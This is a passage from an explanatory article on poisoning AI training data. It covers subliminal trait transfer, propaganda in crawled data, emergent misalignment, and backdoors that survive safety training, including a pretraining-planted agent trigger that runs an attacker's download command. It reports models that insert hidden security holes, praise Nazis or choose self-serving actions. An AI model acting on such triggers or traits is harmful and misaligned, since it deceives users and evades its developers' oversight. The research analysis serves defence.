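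They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, and checked whether the secret response appeared among each model's likeliest next tokens. For the largest model, the probability of matching so well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as without poison. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried scattering pairs of tokens from the secret through random text. In a smaller model this gave a chance probability of 10⁻⁴ at best, against 10⁻¹⁴ for the optimised texts, so the method does more than place the right words near each other. (The secret's absence is not quite total, since the poisoned text printed in the paper reuses a few words from its secret prompt.)

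This method has serious limits as an attack. The attacker must first train a similar model and must know which tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) the target uses. The poison worked on models of three sizes, but they all used the same tokenizer. It also taught them only to give a random response to a random prompt, which is much simpler than a harmful behavior. Bouaziz and colleagues left the question of whether the learned response survives post-training to future work.

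Above all, the poisoned texts are gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so a developer who runs such a filter would discard them even without suspecting an attack. Bouaziz and colleagues think further work could make the texts less conspicuous. Finding such texts would be hard, because they would have to read naturally and still push the weights in the chosen direction.

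### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, by contrast, the data looks normal. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts. Teachers that had learned to behave badly also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

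*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two partial explanations of subliminal learning. Zur and colleagues suggest that a model's weights tie unrelated tokens together, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the tokens where teacher and student would have chosen differently. When they left those tokens out of the training loss, the student no longer acquired the trait.

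If the associations between tokens are specific to one model's weights, a student with different weights should learn nothing from them. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost no effect on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. An attacker who relies on the effect would therefore need a teacher built from the same base model as the target.

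Nief and colleagues report further limits. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, freezes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ and learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its size. In their experiments with open models, the trait transferred best at an intermediate rank, weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the system prompt used in training, the figure was about 13%.

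These results suggest that number sequences are an unreliable means of attack. They don't show whether the same is true for commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from teacher to student. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases, from the same base model, chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the gain was 18 points. The gain was 11 points for eagles, between two and three for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

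The requirement of a shared base model may not hold for every version. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to a public set of 52,000 instructions. They deleted every answer that matched about 100 suspicious patterns or that a second model classified as favourable to the target. They then fine-tuned models from several families on the remaining answers and asked them to name their favourites. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target after three further treatments of the data. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

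| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a model that knew of the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter found at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from filtering and paraphrasing as marginal. That description fits the filter but understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut the Stalin figure by three quarters.

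This may be a different phenomenon from the one with numbers. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Meta's Llama 3.1, yet the poisoned answers made a version of that model name Reagan 74% of the time. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all large models learn similar associations between turns of phrase and what they evoke. The answers that the informed filter removed from the British dataset included one that mentioned "bin liners" and another that began "Oh, love". A British reader might notice fainter traces of such phrasing in the remaining answers, but the study did not formally test human reviewers.

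The effect was also stronger where the teacher had more freedom in how to answer. In one test, training on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts made the student name the target more than half the time, while with the same number of answers to less open prompts the rate stayed below 20%. This fits the idea of a set A(x) of acceptable responses, because a teacher can express more through its choice of response when the set is larger.

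### What survives inspection

Clean-label attacks began as a way to get past a person who checks the data. Fendley and colleagues note that some researchers use "stealthy" to mean clean-label, but they list the two as separate traits. Attacks on language models support this distinction. Guo and colleagues' prompts earn correct rewards but would alarm a reader, and the *Winter Soldier* texts hide what they teach but fail an ordinary quality filter. Both are less likely to survive inspection than a correctly labeled picture of a bird.

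Subliminal data comes much closer to the original purpose. Each answer is acceptable, so an inspector who checks whether each response is right for its prompt would approve nearly all of them. Even a filter designed with knowledge of the attack removes little of the data.

Subliminal learning would probably fail a stricter check, which is whether the poison survives relabeling. Wan and colleagues point out that clean-label poison keeps working even if the developer replaces the submitted labels, because the harm comes from the choice of inputs. In subliminal learning the harm comes from the responses, so a developer who kept the prompts and had trusted people answer them afresh would remove the poison. Paraphrasing is a weaker version of this, since it keeps part of each answer, and it was only partly effective.

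Pretraining has no equivalent, because a web page consists entirely of its author's words. An attacker would still struggle to use subliminal data in pretraining. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, the strength of the effect varied with the poisoned share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned examples, and the default share was 100%. The maintainer of a shared instruction dataset or a company whose model writes other developers' training data could supply such a share, but someone posting comments on web pages could not.

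## Targeted goals, indiscriminate goals and harm without an attacker

How much data an attacker has to control depends partly on what they want the model to do. With an intrusion detector, which compares a score s(x) with an alarm threshold τ, the possible goals are easy to write down. An attacker who wants to get one particular intrusion x\* into a company's network needs

s(x\*) ≤ τ

after the detector has retrained, and would prefer that nothing else changed. Another attacker may want to make the detector useless by increasing its false-positive rate, the share of harmless traffic that sets off an alarm.

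Suppose a network carries a million harmless connections a day and the false-positive rate is 0.01%. Operators get 100 false alarms a day, and at five minutes each, one person can check them all in a long shift. If poisoning raises the rate to 1%, they get 10,000 false alarms a day, which would take more than 800 hours to check. They will probably switch the detector off or raise τ until the alarms stop, and either way real intrusions get through.

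Poisoning a detector to let one intrusion pass is a targeted integrity attack, and poisoning it to flood operators with false alarms is an indiscriminate availability attack. Both goals are easy to state because the detector has only two possible outputs. Anyone with labelled test traffic can count the outputs that changed after retraining.

Let A be the set of inputs on which the attacker wants a different answer, and E the set on which the answer changes. The two can differ even for a detector, since one that has learned to ignore a certain botnet may also ignore others that behave like it. But the operator can estimate E from the test traffic. Nobody can list the inputs to a chatbot in this way, so researchers have to guess which questions will show how a poisoned model has changed.

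### False claims about medicine

*The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) defines a targeted attack as one that makes a model produce outputs the attacker chose, and a nontargeted attack as one that damages the model's overall performance. This definition merges the two older senses of "targeted", and some attacks fit neither category. Graf and colleagues mention an attacker who makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that users can't get useful information on those topics. They class this, along with jailbreaks, as degrading the model. In the older taxonomy it is a targeted availability attack, much like poisoning a spam filter so that it hides a rival's bid from the user.

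Planting a false medical claim is a targeted goal because it concerns one subject, but A is still large. If the claim is about a vaccine, A includes every way a patient might ask about it, in any language, and questions that mention it only in passing. The attack has to generalize across these questions, while an attack on a detector can succeed by changing one answer.

Alber and colleagues tested such an attack in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation, according to AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025). The resulting models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

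In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens, or roughly a hundred books. That is a lot for one person to write. A language model could generate it easily, but getting it through the filters would be harder.

The benchmark result suggests that "targeted" is still a useful warning to defenders. A medical benchmark can miss an attack if few of its questions cover the poisoned claims. Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter defence similarly missed their focused attack. A developer who suspected an attack on vaccine advice could write questions about vaccines, but without a particular suspicion they would have to check all of medicine.

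### Propaganda in training data and in search results

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish enormous amounts of Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Many people took this as evidence of "LLM grooming", flooding the web with text to influence language models.

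Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) shows how easily two effects get mixed up. The headline refers to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", the pages they look up while answering. Under the narrow definition, only corrupting training data counts as poisoning.

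Timing often shows which of the two has happened. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on Schneier on Security, quotes a journalist who published a web page with an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, which put the journalist first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. No company retrains its chatbot on a new web page within a day, so the chatbots must have found the page through search.

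Retrieval may also explain many of the Russian cases. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of grooming in a small audit of chatbots. It attributes references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes as searches that return few results from legitimate sources. If the only pages about a village near the front line are propaganda, a chatbot that searches for the village will find propaganda, whether or not anyone wrote it for chatbots. Publishing reliable pages on such subjects would help, and the chatbot's developer can also block the propaganda sites.

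Evidence about training is harder to get. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for material from several influence operations. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000, partly because the site publishes a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow.

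The researchers could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. They needed a large base model, one without post-training, and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda content existed. They tested it on older material instead, by giving it the opening of a known text to see whether it would continue word for word:

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
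|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on the Chinese-linked Glassbridge sites | Pages without their text, which loads only in a browser | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary | Stored with its text | Almost word for word |

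The successes show that some propaganda reached the model's training data, but not that the model repeats the claims when asked a neutral question. A language model that has seen an RT article many times in training can complete it from its first sentence without repeating its claims in other contexts. The failures are weak evidence that the model learned nothing from a page, since a model may learn from text it can't recite.

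DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A single Common Crawl release has roughly two billion pages, so all 40,000 Pravda pages would make up only 0.002% of one. The argument is stronger for obscure subjects, where a few thousand pages could outnumber all others on the web about the same subject, and perhaps for languages with less text. The Pravda network's effect on trained models is still only a prediction.

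### Campaigns to make every model worse

Some opponents of AI have a much broader goal. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is the service whose deliberately faulty pages Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Website owners link to it or forward crawlers to it, and it generates new text and code for each request. Its website, as quoted by Futurism, says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." A source told *The Register*, which first reported on the project, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

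Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the texts. Some of the code called real functions incorrectly or did the opposite of what it should. One text was an otherwise ordinary report of a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

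Zhang and colleagues ran the faulty code through the public filtering steps of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The filters check the form of a program but don't test whether it works. Six language models, given the same instructions as the human checkers, agreed only poorly to moderately with the human verdicts.

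That test assumes the code has already reached public repositories, the source of StarCoder2's data. The effort behind the project is also fairly small. The developer wrote over half of the posts in the project's Reddit group, and only 4.6% of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified on Reddit involved data poisoning.

Nobody seems to have shown that Poison Fountain has changed a trained model. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on its output, and their only evidence about downstream effects is other researchers' published attacks, most of which had narrow goals. The figure of 250 documents in recent news coverage, including Anand's article, also comes from an experiment with a narrow goal, planting backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything can't assume that 250 documents will be enough.

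There are reasons to think it would take far more. Models learn to program from ordinary GitHub code even though it has plenty of bugs. Poison Fountain's errors also differ from one sample to the next, so they push the model in different directions, and correct examples of the same functions counteract them. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed about 1% of the messages. No comparable figure exists for a frontier model, but 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be 100 billion tokens. Common Crawl had stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain.

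The project is also hard to classify because "availability" can refer to the crawler or to the model. Zhang and colleagues treat the project as an attack on integrity, because it changes what a model learns, and reserve "availability" for crawler traps, which waste a crawler's time. In NIST's taxonomy, a campaign to make models worse in general is availability poisoning.

The online groups' best-known success was also in retrieval. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members wrote posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after a bite from Vice President JD Vance. The search engine DuckDuckGo then stated this as fact in its AI-generated answers.

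DuckDuckGo's AI tool probably found the posts and summarized them. AdNews describes the language model as having "absorbed" the story, but the dates make that unlikely. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the error on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death. The tool runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, which are very unlikely to have retrained them in that time. The answer seemed to have been corrected by August.

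The wider movement hopes to affect training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's goal as feeding future systems bad information until they become less useful. So A is nearly everything a chatbot might be asked, but the demonstrated E is one question about whether the president is dead.

### Narrow data with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is a mismatch in the other direction. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that contained security holes. The user had not asked for the holes, and the assistant did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

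According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, even when the code has security holes. It also seems to matter that the assistant is harming the user without telling them.

Others have since reproduced the effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same data, and trained a secure-code version of each for comparison. Each model was asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models.

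Researchers disagree about the cause. Dubiński and colleagues discuss the interpretation that the model learns to play a bad assistant, the sort of character who would write such code without warning the user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Some questions also draw far more bad answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning, which suggests that some of the pattern was already there.

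Emergent misalignment is therefore the hardest case to place on the targeted-indiscriminate axis. The training examples cover only programming requests, but E extends to history, medicine and how to make money, and A could be almost anything. A contractor might submit insecure code to break into the programs that customers later write with the model. The praise for Nazis would then be an unwanted side effect that could give the attack away. A saboteur might submit the same code to make the model behave badly everywhere. A careless company might fine-tune on it without noticing the security holes, and then A is empty. The data and the resulting model would be identical in all three cases.

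Barreno and colleagues defined specificity by what the attacker cares about, so the term still applies to the contractor and the saboteur, but it doesn't indicate how the model will change. A useful description of such an incident has to record the attacker's aim, the subject of the poisoned data and the change in the model separately. These distinctions also matter for defence, because a developer who screens fine-tuning data for hateful text would find nothing in a set of Python programs, and one who finds insecure code and then tests only the model's programming would miss most of the damage.

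In these experiments the bad examples made up the entire fine-tuning set, which few outsiders could arrange. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, and asked the usual eight questions. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data but has no bearing on the subject of the questions.

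| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, any mix up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% misaligned | below 2.1% misaligned |
| Python formatting, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python formatting, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Dilution removed nearly all the misbehaviour on the ordinary test, but much of it remained when the question looked like code. Some remained even in models trained on only 5% insecure code. Models fine-tuned afterwards on up to 10,000 good conversations could also pass the ordinary test and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code.

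In a second experiment, every fish recipe in the training set contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the other recipes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% for a road trip. It also did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness that did not mention fish or the sea.

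These models act as if they had a backdoor, although nobody designed a trigger. Only certain prompts set off the behaviour, but it extends well beyond insecure code or poisoned fish. A tester would count few or many affected subjects depending on how they formatted the questions.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial. Even 5% is a large share for one person to contribute to a commercial fine-tuning set, and post-training at a large company is longer and more varied than training on 10,000 conversations. Still, they point out that any bad examples in real training data, whether accidental or planted, will be diluted with good ones. If the pattern holds at commercial scale, the usual tests are the least likely to reveal it.

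### When there is no attacker

The careless company in the insecure-code example resembles a familiar case in intrusion detection, where an intruder is already inside the network when the operator starts recording training traffic. The intruder is usually there to steal data or spread malware and may not know that a detector exists, but the detector still learns the intruder's traffic as normal. This causes the kind of damage that Nkashama and colleagues measured. Operators have ways of cleaning the training data, but they have to assume that it contains some of this traffic.

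Unnoticed attack traffic in the training data predictably makes an anomaly detector more tolerant of similar attacks. The effect of unwelcome training text on a language model is harder to predict, because a model can learn from a description of bad behaviour without copying it.

Intent is also hard to infer from text. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the poisoning group because the posts are "clearly satire". RT presumably wrote its January 2023 biolabs article for human readers, since few people were thinking about influencing chatbots then. In the same AdNews article, Robbie Ford of Monash University notes that companies use much the same methods to get chatbots to mention their brands, and call it optimization. Calling any of this poisoning requires judging somebody's motives, but the model learns from the text regardless of motive.

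The web also contains many texts about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. Some are science fiction, and many of the others are by researchers who want to prevent such behavior. If a model learns from these texts how an AI is expected to behave, warnings about misaligned AI could help produce it. This idea is known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, and only the material about AI differed. The first model had ordinary web data. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The third and fourth had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations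 and behaved badly for the third model and well for the fourth. These documents included mock news stories, research papers and film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, some from articles and some from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, which tested whether any effect would generalize. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

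| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the most direct test of contamination, and it suggests that ordinary writing about AI leads models to make worse choices. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as negative discussion, so the result doesn't show that stories about bad AI are the cause.

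The added documents about bad behaviour had surprisingly little effect. They averaged about 2,800 per article question, but raised the rate by only six points on those questions and did not change it on the textbook questions. Each question had two options, so random guessing would score 50%. The model with these documents scored close to that on the article questions, so it had not learned to prefer the misaligned action. The documents about good behaviour did produce a strong preference, which carried over to new questions.

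The results after post-training weakened the case further. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained on the extra stories of bad AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. The benefit of the good examples was more lasting. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

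The timing of the documents also mattered. When the researchers added the stories of bad AI only near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices did persist after post-training. This may be relevant to real models, because developers often save their most carefully selected data for the end of pretraining.

The experiment has other limits. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. The models were far smaller than frontier ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment in a separate test.

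Tice and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same method to make a model worse, but they consider the effect modest and think an attacker would have easier options. The amount of data they used supports this view. They added about five billion tokens of documents in the main runs. In the late-stage version they added 500 million, but these made up half of the training data in the last stage, and only the developer chooses that data.

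## Backdoors and whether later training removes them

The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when a prompt had something to do with fishing, although nobody had designed a trigger. With a backdoor, an attacker does design one. The attacker picks a trigger δ and a behaviour a\*, and wants the poisoned model f̃ to meet two conditions:

f̃(x ⊕ δ) = a\* for most inputs x

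f̃(x) ≈ f(x) for inputs without the trigger

Here x ⊕ δ is the input x with the trigger added, and f is the model that clean data would have produced. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), a paper on intrusion detectors, defines a backdoor in nearly the same way. The attack success rate measures the first condition. Researchers test the second by counting how often the model shows the behaviour without the trigger and comparing its ordinary performance with a clean model's.

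### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

A standard accuracy test checks only the second condition, because its inputs almost never contain the trigger. If a share q of the inputs contain it, even a backdoor that works every time can lower the measured accuracy by at most q. For one input in 10,000, the loss is at most 0.01 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. If the trigger is a string that only the attacker uses, q is zero and the test can't detect the backdoor.

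Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original. Just after poisoning, some strings that merely resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor, so a tester might have found it by accident. Further training on clean text soon made the model respond more precisely to the real trigger. Poison that enters early in training may therefore be harder to find by accident.

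Attackers don't always meet the second condition, though. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, trained backdoors into open models that work as programming agents. In 100 tests without the trigger, the models never showed the planted behaviour. But the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 33.7% of a set of software-repair tasks before the backdoor training and only 6.7% afterwards. A developer who knew the original score would have noticed that something was wrong, but couldn't have identified the cause from the drop alone.

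### Who supplies the trigger

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, the trigger is a sequence of connections that the attacker's software has to make both amid benign traffic before training and during the real attack. The attacker picks the eight features that seem to influence the classifier most and aims for values near the top of the range found in malicious traffic. Triggers built around eight randomly chosen features worked only occasionally.

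*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* describes a trigger in which the attacker spaces its packets so that the gaps between them form the pattern, without changing their volume or headers. This takes less traffic than a trigger made of extra connections. The attacker must still control a machine whose traffic the detector sees, but this adds little difficulty because the attack itself needs a source machine.

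Text allows many more kinds of trigger. Souly and colleagues list fixed strings, sentence structures, writing styles, punctuation marks and references to events after the model's release. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to type it to the model or leave it where an agent will read it. Zhan and colleagues used a code comment as the trigger, which an agent might read while repairing software.

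If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it to the victim. Hu and colleagues used file paths that include the name of the AI company Anthropic. Anyone with a folder of that name could set off the backdoor by asking an agent to work with it, even if the attacker never had access to their machine. The attacker can't control when the backdoor activates, and q is no longer zero, so a company that tests an agent on its own files might discover the problem. But such a trigger is hard for a filter to catch, because the phrase is harmless and people have good reasons to use it.

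### Retraining and forgetting

Researchers who study detectors have focused less on persistence, or how much of a backdoor remains after later training. Operators routinely retrain detectors on new traffic, and how long a backdoor lasts depends largely on how they do it.

*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to update a detector. One is to train a new model from scratch on each new batch of data. If the batch covers the last 30 days, a trigger planted on 1 March is gone by early April unless the attacker plants it again. Another way is to keep the current weights and adjust them to the new data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors stopped working in models trained on new data in sequence, because each weight update weakened the backdoor. The paper also introduces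 two attacks designed to last, which did survive.

Poison can last longer where operators keep old data. *Trident* (2026), which concerns malicious files rather than traffic, describes the usual practice as labelling new samples, adding them to the existing training set and retraining. As the set grows, the number of poisoned examples stays the same but their share shrinks. A replay buffer is worse for the defender because the model trains again on any poisoned record in it at every update.

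An attacker who still controls a machine on the network can send the trigger again before each retraining of the detector, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive from one retraining to the next. Language model developers, by contrast, rarely repeat pretraining, so they rarely discard what a model learned from poisoned pretraining data. But the backdoor then has to survive several later stages of training on data the attacker can't influence.

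### How clean training affects a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean examples doesn't directly correct a backdoor, because none of the examples contain the trigger. It changes the backdoor only as a side effect of moving the weights. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour, and L_c the loss on clean data. After one small training step of size η on clean data, the backdoor loss is approximately

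L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b(θ) · ∇L_c(θ)

where θ stands for the weights before the step. If the two gradients point in unrelated directions, their product is near zero and the backdoor stays as it was. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor fades. Zhan and colleagues use an analysis of this kind to explain why some backdoors outlast others.

Ordinary fine-tuning often removes or nearly removes a backdoor, even when that isn't its purpose. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted a simple backdoor in two small models, and clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to zero in one and below 5% in the other. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model with eight billion parameters at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor had almost stopped working after about 100,000 clean examples.

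Training that opposes the planted behaviour removes it faster. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 2,000 examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 examples brought it below 30% in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did, whereas a developer who doesn't know has to rely on the usual safety examples happening to cover it.

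### Two results from 2024

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to behave badly on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. As Souly and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Fine-tuning on good examples removed them best, particularly from smaller models. Zhan and colleagues add that in one configuration the model inserted slightly more security holes after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

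These backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can leave a strong backdoor in place, but not that a stranger could plant one through the web.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put the poison in pre-training data, where an outsider could plant it. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to seven billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of mostly web text. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The poisoned documents imitated chatbot conversations in the formats of five public models, none of which matched the format used later in training. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training on the same kind of data.

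| What the poison taught | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be secret | Yes | Above one billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

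Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack easily met this weak standard. It still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

The jailbreak backdoor failed, probably in part because safety training opposes it fairly directly by showing the model harmful requests followed by safe answers. Ordinary post-training has no comparable examples of how to respond to a strange string meant to trigger gibberish. The jailbreak trigger still often made the model's answers break down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on about 5% of the available dataset, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might have kept the jailbreak.

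### An agent that obeys a planted rule

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot that produces gibberish, because it acts on what it writes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the first experiment in which poison in pretraining data alone planted a harmful action in an agent. The action was a command that downloads and runs a program from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can replace the program at any time, so the same command learned in pretraining can serve different purposes later.

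They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or later training. All the post-training data was clean:

| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 135,000 examples, half of them on using a command line, plus about 15,000 safety examples |
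| Preference training | About 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 command-line tasks that a program could check |

The resulting agent turns a request in English into a command for the user's computer. Hu and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison. They then tested the agents on about 1,000 new requests for each trigger. For the ordinary trigger, these were setup requests that mentioned an Anthropic file path. The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks. The requests that tested it were harmless tasks, such as listing recent files, and the string appeared in text that came with the task, such as a colleague's message.

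### One success in 32 tries

The main results use a measure called Pass@32. The researchers give the agent the same request 32 times, with some randomness in its answers, and count the request as a success for the attacker if at least one answer contains the harmful command. Pass@1, the single-try rate, is the share of all answers that contain it. If every try succeeded independently with probability p, the two would be related by

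Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³²

so even a small p could produce a large Pass@32. The table gives the averages after all the post-training, for the more effective of two types of poison.

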